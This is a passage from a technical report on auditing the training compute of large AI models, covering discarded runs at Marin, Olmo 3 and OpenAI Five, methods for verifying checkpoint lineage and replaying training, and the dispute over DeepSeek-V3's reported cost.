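The 32-billion-parameter model from Marin, an open project that began at Stanford University, also turned out to have a structural flaw. The team was small, and according to Google Open Source Blog's *Training Marin 32B* (2025), one researcher kept the run going for most of the summer while working on other projects. Marin's retrospective describes what happened and gives the steps, tokens and experiment name for each phase.

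| Phase | Steps | Tokens | In the release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original design | 0 to 80,000 | 2.679 trillion | Yes |
| Attempted repairs | From 80,000 | About 0.02 trillion | No |
| Changed design | 80,000 to 160,000 | 2.684 trillion | Yes |
| First cooldown | 160,000 to 192,000 | 1.074 trillion | No |
| Second cooldown | 160,000 to 192,000 | 1.074 trillion | Yes |

The loss spiked throughout the first phase, and by step 80,000 the team could no longer control the spikes. They tried rebuilding the optimiser's saved state and switching to a different optimiser, but neither worked for long. They then changed the model's design by adding QK-Norm, which keeps certain internal values from growing too large, and continued training from the old weights. The loss jumped, then recovered within about 10 billion tokens.

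A cooldown is a final training phase that lowers the learning rate and uses better data. The first cooldown showed the team that test questions were in the training data and that the program wasn't shuffling the data well enough. The team returned to step 160,000, fixed both problems and reran the cooldown.

An outsider can check these totals from the step counts. Most steps used 8,192 sequences of 4,096 tokens each, and 80,000 such steps would process 2.684 trillion tokens. The first phase processed slightly fewer because the team had fewer chips for 2,510 steps and used 7,680 sequences in each. Subtracting the difference gives 2.679 trillion, which matches the table.

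The released model's official total is 6.437 trillion tokens, or about 1.24 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The discarded phases, mostly the first cooldown, used another 2.1 × 10²³ FLOP, equal to 17% of the official total. According to the retrospective, the official total excludes this compute. Marin's model card also lists the abandoned phases with their issue numbers, so someone who starts from the released weights can find them.

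An auditor could make the biggest mistake at the third phase, which looks like a new model because it has a new experiment name and a different architecture. Counting from there would miss 42% of the tokens. A single setting, which names the step-80,000 checkpoint, links this phase to the earlier training.

Hugging Face and Marin both discovered during training that something was wrong with their models. Hugging Face discarded its work on SmolLM3's first trillion tokens, while Marin continued from its flawed first phase. The compute for Marin's first phase therefore counts under the surviving-work rule, but not the compute for SmolLM3's discarded tokens.

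#### Gaps in a very open record

Marin's retrospectives are summaries written after training. Marin warns that the one for its earlier 8-billion-parameter model may contain minor errors, and it does seem to. Marin describes the final phase as running from 11.1 to 12.75 trillion tokens, a difference of 1.65 trillion, but elsewhere gives its length as 1.34 trillion. It also describes the same increase in batch size as 50% in one place and a tripling in another. The individual step sizes support the tripling. The token discrepancy changes the model's total by only about 2%, but an auditor would need the original logs to resolve it.

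For that model, the team kept a full checkpoint every 20,000 steps and deleted the temporary ones in between. Because the batch size grew, the gap between these full checkpoints rose from 84 billion to 336 billion tokens. The team also ran several side experiments from saved checkpoints, including one of about 100 billion tokens to find out why the model responded poorly to later training. The retrospective lists these experiments but doesn't give their total compute.

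The retrospective doesn't list chip-hours for the 32-billion-parameter model or the number of times the cloud provider reclaimed the machines. The team started on spare capacity that the provider could take back at any time, and moved to reserved chips at step 21,010. An outsider can therefore calculate the number of operations in the surviving steps very precisely, but not the compute lost before that move.

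### Olmo 3's cluster and its runs

Ettinger and colleagues report that about 56 days passed between the start of training and the evaluation of Olmo 3 Think 32B, with 1,024 H100 chips dedicated to the project. They price the resulting 1.38 million GPU-hours at $2.75 million. They present this as the cost of applying their best recipe, so it excludes development work, which took over four times as many GPU-hours as the final runs.

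The 56-day figure is about 156,000 GPU-hours more than the model's ancestor runs used. Most of the difference probably comes from the first 9.5 days of pre-training, when the main run used only 512 chips. The other half of the cluster could have supplied about 117,000 GPU-hours in that time. The 56-day figure doesn't show whether those chips sat idle or ran experiments, so an auditor would have to look for jobs on them. Another half-day went to evaluating, merging and confirming checkpoints, when most of the chips may have been little used.

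The institute also publishes intermediate checkpoints that outsiders can use. For *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026), researchers downloaded a checkpoint of OLMo 2 1B, an earlier and smaller model, with its optimiser state and continued training from it. They compared four blocks of weights with the copy on Hugging Face and found that they matched exactly. The checkpoint's published name includes the step, 1,907,359, and the token count, 4,001 billion, so anyone can calculate that each step used about 2.1 million tokens.

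### OpenAI Five, which did both

OpenAI spent ten months training OpenAI Five, which beat the world champions at the video game Dota 2 in 2019. The game and the team's ideas kept changing, so the team modified the network more than 20 times and transferred the trained weights each time, a process they called "surgery". They then trained a second version, "Rerun", from random weights using the final design and settings, which added to the project's total compute.

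| | OpenAI Five | Rerun |
|---|---|---|
| Length of training | 10 months | 2 months |
| Compute reported by OpenAI | 770 petaflop/s-days | 150 petaflop/s-days |
| In FLOP | 6.7 × 10²² | 1.3 × 10²² |

A petaflop/s-day is the compute used by running a quadrillion operations per second for a day. Rerun used about a fifth of the original's compute and won over 98% of its games against it.

All of the original model's compute counts toward it, because its weights were kept through every change. If OpenAI had released only Rerun, the surviving-work rule would have given a figure one-fifth as large, even though Rerun was the better player. The Commission's rule would probably give the same result, since Rerun drew mainly on what people had learnt from the original. But OpenAI couldn't have trained Rerun at the start, because finding the final design took the first ten months. The whole-project rule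 would count the compute for both models, a total of 8.0 × 10²² FLOP.

A clean rerun is expensive, so few developers would do one just to lower the compute attributed to a model. But they may have other good reasons to do one, such as getting a model that is easier to maintain. An auditor who sees an unusually smooth run, with no changes to the settings, should ask what the team trained before it.

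### How much compute do restarts take?

The logs measure different things, so the shares below aren't estimates of one quantity.

| Model | Share | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| OPT-175B | 39–48% of chip time | Crashes, rollbacks, idle chips and slow running |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Under 10% of time | Interruptions in one 54-day period |
| SmolLM3 | About 20% of chip time | Downtime in the final attempt, and perhaps some later training |
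| Olmo 3 32B, main phase | About 20% of chip time | Crashes and slowdowns |
| Marin 32B | 15% of all tokens | Phases discarded on purpose |

For recent runs, roughly 10–20% of chip time seems a reasonable first guess for the share lost to crashes and downtime. The share of operations lost is probably smaller, since much of that time is spent finding the fault and reloading the model. Deliberately discarded work can be just as large. SmolLM3's abandoned trillion tokens and Marin's first cooldown were separate decisions that could not have been predicted from failure rates.

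An auditor who can't separate idle time from discarded steps can still estimate a range for the compute used. The token count gives the minimum, and the full chip time at the run's normal speed gives the maximum. The maximum is about 1.1 times the minimum for Llama 3, 1.25 times for SmolLM3 and Olmo 3, and 1.85 times for OPT-175B. If both figures are on the same side of a legal threshold, the auditor doesn't need a more exact one.

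### Are these developers typical?

Public training logbooks are probably not representative of frontier training runs. ML Engineering's *Resources* (2024), a list of such logbooks, had six entries in February 2024. Two came from BigScience, and the others came from Meta, Tsinghua, Hugging Face and Bloomberg. None came from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. The most detailed recent logs come from open projects whose models are far smaller than frontier models.

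Estimates based on public logs could be biased in either direction. Marin had one full-time engineer and borrowed hardware, so a large company with a dedicated operations team would probably recover from failures faster. But a company using 100,000 chips has more failures to recover from, and its new designs may be harder to stabilise. Developers may also be less willing to publish an embarrassing log. Every run discussed here produced a working model, while projects that failed entirely usually leave no public record.

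Even an open account is selective. Hugging Face complains that most research reports show only what worked, but says it tried to tell an organised story instead of listing everything it did. Marin's *Selected Experiment Reports* links each experiment to a discussion, a set of curves and a short conclusion, but covers only some experiments. Meta writes in *Democratizing access to large-scale language models with OPT-175B* that most companies that report a model's carbon footprint leave out experiments, which can take ten times as much compute as the final run.

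Announcing a run before anyone knows how it will turn out can reduce the bias. Marin did this in 2026 with a run of about 10²³ FLOP, according to a repost of a message by Percy Liang, who leads Marin. Liang (2026), in *Marin preregistered the loss for a 1e23 FLOPs MoE run*, reports that the team published its expected loss, 2.252, before launch. The team wanted to test its forecasting, but the announcement also meant that outsiders would have known about the run if it had failed.

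### What the records include

Reports from 2026 suggest that fuller logs haven't become routine. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) lists about 53,200 GPU-hours for what it calls the released lineage and says this excludes tests, discarded runs, retries, ablations and experimental branches. The entries also differ in what they count. One stage includes all the time allocated on the cluster, including start-up and recovery, while the reinforcement-learning entry covers only the run that led to the release. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026) explains that the configurations and raw logs kept vary by experiment.

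The table compares what the main logs and reports contain. None accounts for all the chip time the developer had available, so an outsider could not calculate the unassigned compute from any of them.

| Model | Restarts | Discarded steps | Side runs | Hardware held | Main omission |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-175B | Manual ones counted, automatic ones estimated | Described, without a total | Some changes tried during the run | 992 chips, over 100 machines replaced | How much missing time was idle |
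| BLOOM | Dated curves published during training | No total in the summaries | Separate log of earlier experiments | 384 chips and 32 in reserve | Chip-hours by purpose |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 466 in 54 days | No total | Not in the failure figures | 16,384 chips | The rest of the run |
| SmolLM3 | Three launches described, later restarts not counted | About 1 trillion tokens | GPU-hours by group | 384 chips and a spare machine | Post-training |
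| Marin 32B | Step numbers for the main changes | About 1.09 trillion tokens | Named and linked | Type of chip and when it changed | Chip-hours and forced stops |
| Olmo 3 32B | A lost day mentioned | No total | GPU-hours by stage | 1,024 chips for 56 days | Failed runs separate from ablations |

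## Can the checkpoints confirm the recorded lineage?

The checkpoints can partly confirm the recorded lineage. Each arrow in a lineage graph represents the developer's claims that the later checkpoint descends from the earlier one and that the recorded training turned one into the other. An auditor who has the checkpoints can test the first claim by comparing weights and the second by repeating some of the training. Researchers have shown that both checks can work, though mostly on models far smaller than those near the legal thresholds. Even a perfect result would confirm only that the recorded training happened, not that the records include all the training.

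### Do two models share an ancestor?

Each layer of a language model contains thousands of hidden units in an arbitrary order. Swapping two units along with their connections doesn't change what the model computes. Which unit does which job depends largely on the random starting weights, so unit 17 in one model has no particular similarity to unit 17 in a model that started from different random weights. In a model and its fine-tuned descendant, the two units numbered 17 are normally still each other's closest match.

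Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Independence Tests for Language Models*, turned this into a statistical test:

1. Take the same layer from both models and pair up their units so that the pairs are as similar as possible overall.
2. Calculate the correlation between the positions of the paired units. It is close to 1 if unit 17 pairs with unit 17 and so on, and close to 0 if the pairing looks random.
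3. Convert the correlation into a p-value, which is the probability that two independently started models would give a correlation at least that high.
4. Combine the p-values from all the layers.

The p-value is exact whatever text the models trained on, as long as the training method treats all units alike, which standard methods do.

Zhu and colleagues tried this on 21 models that share the architecture of Meta's Llama 7B. Of the 210 possible pairs, 69 are related, and all 69 gave negligible p-values. For Llama 2 and four of its descendants, the p-values were below 2.2 × 10⁻³⁰⁸, the limit of the number format. For four unrelated models, they ranged from 0.16 to 0.88. One of the descendants, Llemma, had trained on a further 750 billion tokens, equal to 37.5% of Llama 2's own training tokens. The test also showed that Miqu, a leaked 70-billion-parameter model from the French company Mistral,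 was related to Llama 2 70B.

To check for false alarms, the team trained two 7-billion-parameter models on the same data, changing only the starting weights and the order of the text. Four versions of the test at four points in training gave 16 p-values, the lowest of which was 0.027, about what chance would produce. But the comparison covered only the first 18 billion tokens of training.

In the invented project, this test could settle whether the main run started from random weights or from the abandoned attempt. That one parent link pushed the EU total over the threshold. The auditor should compare the last checkpoint of the abandoned attempt with an early checkpoint of the main run, not with the release. The main run's first 250 billion tokens would equal only 5% of the abandoned attempt's training, well within the range that Llemma covers. The full run would equal 300%. The test might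 still work at that point, given how extreme Llemma's p-value was, but the Llemma result doesn't prove it.

The exact test also requires both models to have the same architecture, and it fails if somebody has reordered the units. In many current language models, each hidden unit has two sets of incoming weights, and any reordering has to move both together. Zhu and colleagues therefore offer a second test, which pairs up the two models' units twice, once with each set of weights, and checks whether the pairings agree. The result behaved like a p-value on the 141 unrelated pairs, though it isn't an exact one. The test still flagged a fine-tuned model when the researchers replaced any one of its 32 feed-forward layers and trained the replacement from scratch.

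This version can also compare layers between models of different sizes. Zhu and colleagues used it to identify which layers Meta kept from Llama 3.1 8B when it cut that model down to make Llama 3.2 3B. Such a link matters because, under the Commission's rule on inherited weights, the larger model's training compute counts toward the smaller model's total. The method would also suit Marin 32B, since its team changed the design partway through training.

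Neither test can distinguish a parent from a sibling. The discarded third branch in the invented project would look related to the release because both descend from the same pre-trained checkpoint, even though the release contains nothing learnt in that branch. A positive result therefore shows a shared origin, but the auditor still needs the records to tell an ancestor run from a side run.

### Comparing answers instead of weights

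An auditor may have access only to a public service, for example when checking that customers are using the model in the developer's registry. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) describes a test that needs only the models' answers. The researchers send random prompts to the suspect model and its suspected parent, avoiding prompts with an obvious next word, and count how often the two choose the same next token. Unrelated models sometimes agree too, so the researchers also measure how often the suspect model agrees with a set of control models. They conclude that it derives from the suspected parent only if it agrees with that parent significantly more often than with every control.

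The controls are essential. Zhu and colleagues found that two unrelated models gave outputs closer to Llama 2's than CodeLlama did, even though CodeLlama descends from Llama 2.

Nikolić and colleagues tested their method on more than 600 models from Hugging Face. With 3,000 prompts, 90–95% of the parent links it reported were correct (precision), and it found 80–90% of the real links (recall). For models with under 1 billion parameters, going from 500 to 2,000 prompts raised recall from 56% to 77% but lowered precision from 95% to 92%, because the test began to pick up similarities unrelated to descent. Using too few control models also reduced precision. With four chosen at random, it was 55% for models of 1–4 billion parameters and less than 10% for the smaller, more varied ones.

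Those figures come from searching a whole set of possible parents. When the researchers instead named one suspected parent in advance, precision was close to 100% and recall was about the same. That is closer to an auditor's situation, because an auditor starts with the parent listed in the records. Still, missing one real link in ten is poor compared with the weight-based tests, so comparing answers makes sense mainly when the weights are unavailable.

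A newer method, *Stemma* (2026), suits an auditor who holds a registered checkpoint and wants to compare it with a public service. It uses the registered model's scores for each possible next token but needs only ordinary text from the service. It treats two deployments of one model as related even when their configurations differ. Both methods assume that the developer hasn't altered its service to evade the test.

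### Rebuilding a family tree

If the records are missing altogether, an auditor may have the checkpoints but not know which were derived from which. In *Unsupervised Model Tree Heritage Recovery*, Horwitz, Shul and Hoshen (2024) try to reconstruct the whole tree of descent from the weights, because over 60% of the models on Hugging Face lack information about their parents.

The method first measures the distance between the weights of every pair of models. A model is usually closest to its parent or a child. In a test tree of 21 models, weight distance had a 0.99 correlation with the number of steps separating two models.

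The distance between two models doesn't show which came first. Horwitz and colleagues infer the order from kurtosis, a measure of how many extreme values a set of numbers contains. In their experiments, the kurtosis of the weights rose almost steadily during general training and fell during fine-tuning for a narrow task. The user has to say which kind of training each model had, because higher kurtosis suggests a later model in general training but an earlier one in fine-tuning. An algorithm then looks for the tree with the smallest total distance, with a penalty for links that seem to run from a later model to an earlier one.

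The main experiments used groups of 105 image-recognition models that descended from five unrelated ancestors. The table gives the share of links that the method placed correctly and pointed in the right direction.

| How the models were related | Correct links |
|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 94% |
| LoRA, a cheaper method that trains a small addition to the weights | 96–100% |
| A mixture of the two | 83–90% |
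| Full fine-tuning, in one deeper tree of 121 models | 79% |

For the mixture, the paper's text gives 90% and its table gives 83% for the group as a whole.

Horwitz and colleagues also tested the method on five versions of Stable Diffusion, an image generator whose developers had documented the true history. It got every link right except one, identifying version 1.4 as a child of version 1.3 when the two were siblings. An auditor who relied on that tree would add all the training that produced version 1.3 to version 1.4's ancestor compute. The method is therefore better for checking records than for replacing them. If a checkpoint's nearest relative isn't its recorded parent, the auditor should investigate the discrepancy.

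### Merging and distillation

A family tree gives each model one parent, but a merged model has at least two. Horwitz and colleagues ran only a preliminary experiment on finding both parents. Zhu and colleagues' tests would show that the merged model is related to its parents, but also to every other model derived from the same base.

The auditor can check a recorded merge by repeating it. In the invented project, the developer claims to have averaged two branches. The auditor can average them again and compare the result with the release, which should match apart from rounding. If the developer had secretly included the third branch, the weights would differ throughout the model. The calculation takes almost no compute, but the auditor needs the final checkpoint of each branch and the proportions in which the developer mixed them.

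Distillation is harder to confirm because the student is trained on its teacher's text instead of inheriting its weights. Zhu and colleagues define a student as independent of its teacher if the two had separate random starts, so their test isn't meant to link them. The test did flag DistilGPT-2, a distilled version of GPT-2, probably because its developers also copied some of GPT-2's layers. The invented 70-billion-parameter model copied nothing from its 400-billion-parameter teacher, so comparing weights would miss a link that accounts for 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP under the causal-history rule. A student's answers may resemble its teacher's, but an auditor couldn't tell from the resemblance how much text the teacher wrote, so the evidence has to come from the data manifest.

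### Repeating part of the training

A confirmed parent link doesn't show how much compute the training between two checkpoints used. A developer could name the right parent and still report only half the training tokens. The direct way to check is to load the earlier checkpoint, rerun the recorded training and see whether it leads to the later one.

Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021), in *Proof-of-Learning*, were among the first to make this a formal procedure.

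1. During training, the developer saves checkpoints at intervals and logs the settings and the examples in every batch.
2. The developer also records where the starting weights came from. They must be either a random draw from a stated distribution or the result of an earlier run with a valid proof of its own.
3. The verifier chooses some pairs of consecutive checkpoints and repeats the recorded steps between them.
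4. The verifier accepts each pair if the recalculated weights are close enough to the recorded ones.

The second requirement means that the proofs of successive runs form a chain, like the path back through a lineage graph. The developer has to log more but can keep its training method. Jia and colleagues argued that inventing a training history by working backwards from the finished weights would take at least as much computing as honest training. Other researchers later showed that people could forge these early proofs.

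The scheme also had a different purpose from a compute audit. Jia and colleagues wanted to stop someone with a stolen model from claiming to have trained it, which would overstate the computing that person had done. An auditor instead has to catch a developer that understates its computing to stay below a legal threshold, and that developer may have plenty of time and hardware to prepare a false account.

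#### Proof of training data

In *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) wanted a procedure that would catch any false account a developer could feasibly compute, even one that took more work than the original training. The developer hands over a transcript containing the training data in order, the code and settings, and the checkpoints. The auditor can then run several tests on it.

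The first test checks the starting point. The developer must calculate its random seed from hashes of the entire dataset, and the seed determines both the starting weights and the order of the data. Changing one character in the dataset changes both completely, so it is very difficult to invent a different dataset afterwards that would produce the same finished model. If new data arrives during training, the developer calculates a new seed for it.

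The second test uses the fact that a model temporarily remembers what it has just read:

**Memorisation = average loss on unseen text − loss on the training text**

For each stretch of training, this figure should jump at the checkpoint saved right after it. If it doesn't, the checkpoint probably wasn't trained on that text. The auditor only has to run the model on a sample of the data, not train it. With a 1% sample, this test and the check on the data order together use about 1.3% of the original training compute, which would be 8 × 10²² FLOP for the invented main run.

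The third test looks at how far the weights moved between checkpoints. An unusually large movement suggests that more happened in that segment than the transcript shows. The auditor can then retrain the suspicious segment and calculate an error:

**Replay error = distance between the replayed and recorded checkpoints ÷ average distance of the two from the starting checkpoint**

Some error is normal because of small hardware differences. Repeated honest replays show how much to allow.

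Choi and colleagues tested this on GPT-2 with 124 million parameters, which they trained on about 8.8 billion tokens. They also examined published checkpoints from Pythia, a family of open models, up to 1 billion parameters. The memorisation effect was stronger in larger models, which is encouraging, but weaker near the end of training, when the learning rate is low. The GPT-2 run took about 6.6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, roughly a millionth of the hypothetical main run.

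In the experiment most relevant to compute accounting, the researchers secretly added text to a single segment, either 50% more from the same source or 5% more from a collection of computer code. The memorisation test missed both additions because an auditor can't test text they don't know about. But the weights moved unusually far in that segment, and retraining it gave a clearly different checkpoint. The researchers concede that a modest amount of extra data in a few segments could go undetected, since the auditor wouldn't know which ones to retrain. They describe their tests as heuristics and an opening proposal, not a guarantee.

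The procedure also excludes reinforcement learning, because the model generates its own training data during the run, so the data can't be fixed in advance. Reinforcement learning took about 8% of the GPU-hours in Olmo 3's final runs, so the gap there would be fairly small. It would be larger for a developer that uses a larger share of its compute for that stage.

### How many segments to replay

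Replaying a whole run would double its cost, so an auditor would replay a random sample. If a fraction *f* of the segments is false and the auditor replays *k* of them, then

**Chance of catching at least one = 1 − (1 − f)ᵏ**

With 5% of segments false, 20 replays give a 64% chance and 60 replays give a 95% chance.

The chance depends on the number of replays, not their length, so checking short segments takes much less compute. At 19.5 hours for every 250 billion tokens, the invented main run would take 1,170 hours on its 4,096 chips. If the developer kept a checkpoint every hour, there would be 1,170 segments of about 5.4 × 10²¹ FLOP each, compared with 60 segments of 1.05 × 10²³ FLOP each if it kept one every 19.5 hours.

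| Segments replayed | Cost with hourly checkpoints | Cost with 19.5-hour checkpoints |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1.1 × 10²³ FLOP (1.7% of the run) | 2.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP (33%) |
| 60 | 3.2 × 10²³ FLOP (5.1%) | 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP (100%) |

Replaying sixty one-hour segments would take about 246,000 chip-hours and cost $370,000 to $740,000 at $1.50–$3 per chip-hour. Few developers would keep every hourly checkpoint. When checkpoints are further apart, Choi and colleagues suggest that the auditor pick one of the long segments, the developer retrain it while saving checkpoints more often, and the auditor replay a few of the shorter segments. The developer would then pay for most of the computing.

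The number of replays needed for a 95% chance of catching at least one false segment is roughly 3 divided by *f*. If only 1% of segments were false, the auditor would need about 300 replays, or a quarter of the invented run. But false records that rare seldom matter for a compute total. Suppose a developer wants to hide an extra 30% beyond the reported total. If it doubles the compute in each false segment, 30% of the segments must be false, and 20 replays would catch at least one 99.9% of the time. To confine the extra work to 5% of the segments, it would have to put seven times the recorded compute into each. The weights would probably move so far in those segments that the auditor could tell which ones to replay.

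Random sampling is much worse at finding a false parent link. If the invented developer hid that its main run began from the abandoned attempt, only the recorded starting point of the first segment would be false. Sixty segments chosen at random from 1,170 would include that segment about 5% of the time. The auditor should therefore always replay the first segment from the recorded seed, along with the segments on either side of every restart, rollback, branch and design change, and choose only the remaining replays at random.

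The formula also assumes that replaying a false segment always exposes it. If replay exposes only 80% of false segments, the chance of catching at least one with 60 replays falls from 95% to 91%. False alarms are a bigger problem. If 1% of honest segments fail because of hardware noise or poor logging, an honest developer has a 45% chance of failing at least one of 60 replays. A replay will fail unless the log shows what the program did, and poor logging is quite likely in a troubled run, where jobs restart often and engineers change settings by hand.

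### When chips give different answers

Different types of chip can give slightly different results for the same calculation because they divide it up differently, and rounding can make a sum depend on the order in which the numbers are added. Over thousands of training steps, these differences grow until the chips produce weights that no longer match. An auditor therefore has to allow some mismatch, which leaves room for false records.

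*Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024) describes a way to make the results match exactly. The chips calculate in 64 bits and round each intermediate result to 32 bits, which removes most differences because they are in the extra digits. Occasionally a result falls so close to a rounding boundary that one chip would round up and the other down. In those cases, the developer logs the direction and the auditor copies it. The method reproduced training exactly across three types of NVIDIA chip, for an image model with 23 million parameters and for GPT-2 with 117 million.

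Exact replication lets the auditor compare hashes instead of whole checkpoints. Srivastava and colleagues arrange the hashes in a Merkle tree, in which each hash summarises the ones below it and the top one summarises the entire run. If the auditor repeats the training and the top hashes match, every checkpoint matches. If they differ, the auditor and developer search down the tree, halving the range each time, for the first checkpoint where they disagree. With 1,170 checkpoints, this takes about 11 comparisons. A judge then has to repeat only one segment to decide who is right. This step also protects the developer from a mistaken or dishonest auditor.

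In this scheme the auditor repeats the entire run, which is infeasible for a frontier model. But the rounding log should work just as well for a sample of segments. The extra precision is a more serious obstacle. Developers train large language models mostly in 16-bit arithmetic because chips run it much faster, and few would accept a big slowdown to make an audit easier.

Replaying segments on the same type of chip, with settings that fix the order of calculations, would be simpler. These settings also slow training, and Srivastava and colleagues note that they exist only within one chip type. The auditor would then need access to a suitable cluster, quite possibly the developer's own. Choi and colleagues suggest a cluster that both sides trust, with no outside network connection, to keep the data and weights confidential.

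### Cryptographic proofs of training

In principle, the developer could supply a cryptographic proof that a particular calculation produced the final weights, and an auditor could check it without repeating the calculation or seeing the data. The obstacle is the time it takes to generate the proof. Srivastava and colleagues cite a 2024 system that needed 22 minutes to prove one training step on 16 inputs for VGG-11, a fairly small image-recognition network. VGG-11 is the largest model they mention for proofs of training, and most such systems handle only much simpler models, such as logistic regression.

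Choi and colleagues' GPT-2 run had 18,000 steps. Proving them one after another at 22 minutes each would take nine months, even if a step on half a million tokens were as easy to prove as one on 16 images. Proof systems may have become faster since 2024, but they would have to improve enormously to cover a run near the EU threshold.

Some chips, including the H100, can instead run a program in a protected area and sign a statement about what they ran. This is much faster than a cryptographic proof, though it still slows training. The guarantee depends on the chip's secret key, and Srivastava and colleagues warn that it fails completely if an attacker extracts the key from even one chip.

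### Training that leaves no trace in the release

If all of these checks worked perfectly on frontier models, an auditor could confirm almost all of the total under the surviving-work rule, because every operation that rule counts lies on a path to the released weights. The Commission's rule would be harder to verify, because replaying the training would show that the model was trained on 2 trillion tokens of synthetic text, but not how many more tokens the developer generated and discarded.

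These tests cannot detect side runs, including ablations and sweeps. A complete transcript of SmolLM3's successful attempt would pass every test, and so would a transcript of Marin's, whether its team had run one cooldown or five.

Even the random seed in Choi and colleagues' scheme cannot be used to tell whether a developer trained other candidates. The seed includes a number that the developer can choose, so that a team can run several experiments on the same data. The selected model's transcript would be valid whether the team had trained one candidate or ten. To find any others, an auditor has to account for the cluster's chip time.

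## Where can compute drop out of the reported figure?

Compute can drop out of a reported figure without anyone recording a false number, because the total depends on how the developer classifies each run and where it starts counting. An auditor who finds compute missing has to decide whether the omission is a permitted exclusion, a doubtful classification or a misstatement.

A *permitted exclusion* is compute that the counting rule leaves out. Under the Commission's rule, the invented developer can omit the 3.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP of ablations and sweeps if its researchers judged the results themselves. In a *doubtful classification*, the facts are on record but it's unclear how the rule applies to them, as when a developer trains three full-size models, releases one and describes the other two as experiments. A *misstatement* contradicts the facts. For example, the invented developer might report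 that its main run started from random weights when the run had loaded the abandoned attempt's checkpoint. A misstatement can be an honest mistake, and none of the real examples below is a proven misstatement.

Under the surviving-work rule, the total depends only on where the weights came from, so renaming a run doesn't change it. Under the Commission's rule, the total also depends on how work contributed to the model, so a run's name can affect it.

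### DeepSeek-V3's $5.6 million

The best-known dispute over a training figure concerns DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) breaks down the cost of training the company's V3 language model on NVIDIA H800 chips, a version of the H100 made for the Chinese market.

| Stage | GPU-hours | Cost at $2 per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
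| Extension to longer texts | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
| Post-training | 5,000 | $0.010 million |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5.576 million |

The $2 is an assumed rental price. According to the introduction, the total covers only the official training and excludes "prior research and ablation experiments on architectures, algorithms, or data". The abstract gives the same GPU-hours for the model's "full training", without that caveat.

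The figure for the final run is plausible. V3 uses 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token, so training it on 14.8 trillion tokens took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a third of the EU threshold. Epoch AI compared this with the reported hours and got a utilisation of about 23%. It wondered why the run had been so expensive, given such low utilisation, and found no evidence of under-reporting.

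The pre-training hours could still be slightly low. They equal exactly 14.8 trillion tokens times the 180,000 GPU-hours that DeepSeek gives for each trillion. This suggests that DeepSeek multiplied a typical rate by the token count instead of adding up its job records. If so, the total may leave out time lost to crashes, although DeepSeek reports no rollbacks.

DeepSeek describes some of the excluded work in the same document. To test two design choices, it trained eight models, four with 2.4 billion active parameters and four with 20.9 billion. By the shortcut formula, they took about 3.6 × 10²³ FLOP, or 11% of V3's pre-training. The excluded experiments took at least this much compute, since DeepSeek had no reason to publish every one.

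### How the figure lost its scope

In January 2025, DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model built on V3, and the $5.6 million figure was reported around the world. Quartz wrote that DeepSeek claimed to have developed its December model for less than $6 million, although development covers far more than the final run. SiliconANGLE's *Tech stocks tank as Chinese startup DeepSeek stuns AI world* (2025) applied the figure to R1, and the NZ Herald attributed that claim to DeepSeek.

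The error continued well after the first week of news coverage. An academic review, *Challenges and Applications of Large Language Models* (2025), attributes the 2.788 million GPU-hours to an updated V3 released in March 2025, three months after DeepSeek published the number. It then compares the cost with about $100 million for OpenAI's GPT-4o, without explaining what either figure covers.

Critics argued that the real cost was much higher. *DeepSeek Debates* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025), an analysis for the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, compares the $6 million to the price of one part in a product's bill of materials. It estimates that DeepSeek had spent well over $500 million on hardware during its history and had access to about 50,000 chips of NVIDIA's Hopper generation, which includes the H100 and H800. But DeepSeek shares those chips with High-Flyer, the hedge fund that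 created it, and the two use them for trading, research and serving customers as well as training. The estimate therefore covers the companies' hardware rather than the compute used for V3.

Fortune (2025) reported that several experts thought DeepSeek's claims were misleading or untrue. It quoted Alexandr Wang, head of the data company Scale AI, who said he understood that DeepSeek had about 50,000 H100s. Patel and colleagues disagreed, because their count of 50,000 chips included some weaker than the H100.

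The main reply is that DeepSeek had stated what its figure covered. heise online's *DeepSeek* quoted the exclusion in full. Interconnects' *DeepSeek V3 and the actual cost of training frontier AI models*, a newsletter article, had called the cited numbers "not yet true" but later added a note that this referred mostly to the public reaction, since DeepSeek had been explicit about the limits. That seems fair. The critics were right about the headlines, but DeepSeek did not misstate its figure, because it said what was excluded. It could have prevented some of the confusion by putting the caveat in the abstract.

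If V3's final run took the same share of spending as MiniMax's or OpenAI's final runs, developing V3 would have cost roughly $25 million to $58 million. That is several times the headline figure and about a tenth or less of the hardware estimate, neither of which measures development cost. The range is only a guide, because those shares are based on a company's entire R&D spending rather than a single project's.

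### Counting from an inherited checkpoint

DeepSeek's first paper on R1 gave no compute figure. Patel and colleagues suspected that a figure would have revealed more chips than DeepSeek admitted to having. In September 2025, DeepSeek added the figure in an updated version of *DeepSeek-R1* (2025).

| Work | H800 GPU-hours | Cost at $2 per hour |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero, an earlier reasoning model | 101,000 | $202,000 |
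| Creating examples for fine-tuning | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| R1 | 41,000 | $82,000 |
| Total | 147,000 | $294,000 |

DeepSeek reports using 512 chips, a quarter of the number in V3's cluster. The reported total cost is less than a third of the $1 million that Epoch AI had estimated from the first paper. If that figure is accurate, the training runs would not have revealed a hidden stock of chips. But the figure is DeepSeek's own, and it excludes preparatory experiments on a 30-billion-parameter model. DeepSeek mentions running these on older A100 chips but doesn't give the hours.

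The larger omission is V3, the base model for R1. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* reports below its headline that DeepSeek made R1 for $300,000, and gives the base model's additional cost of about $6 million only in the text. The Decoder's *Deepseek says training its R1 model cost just $294,000* also mentions V3 only in the body of the article.

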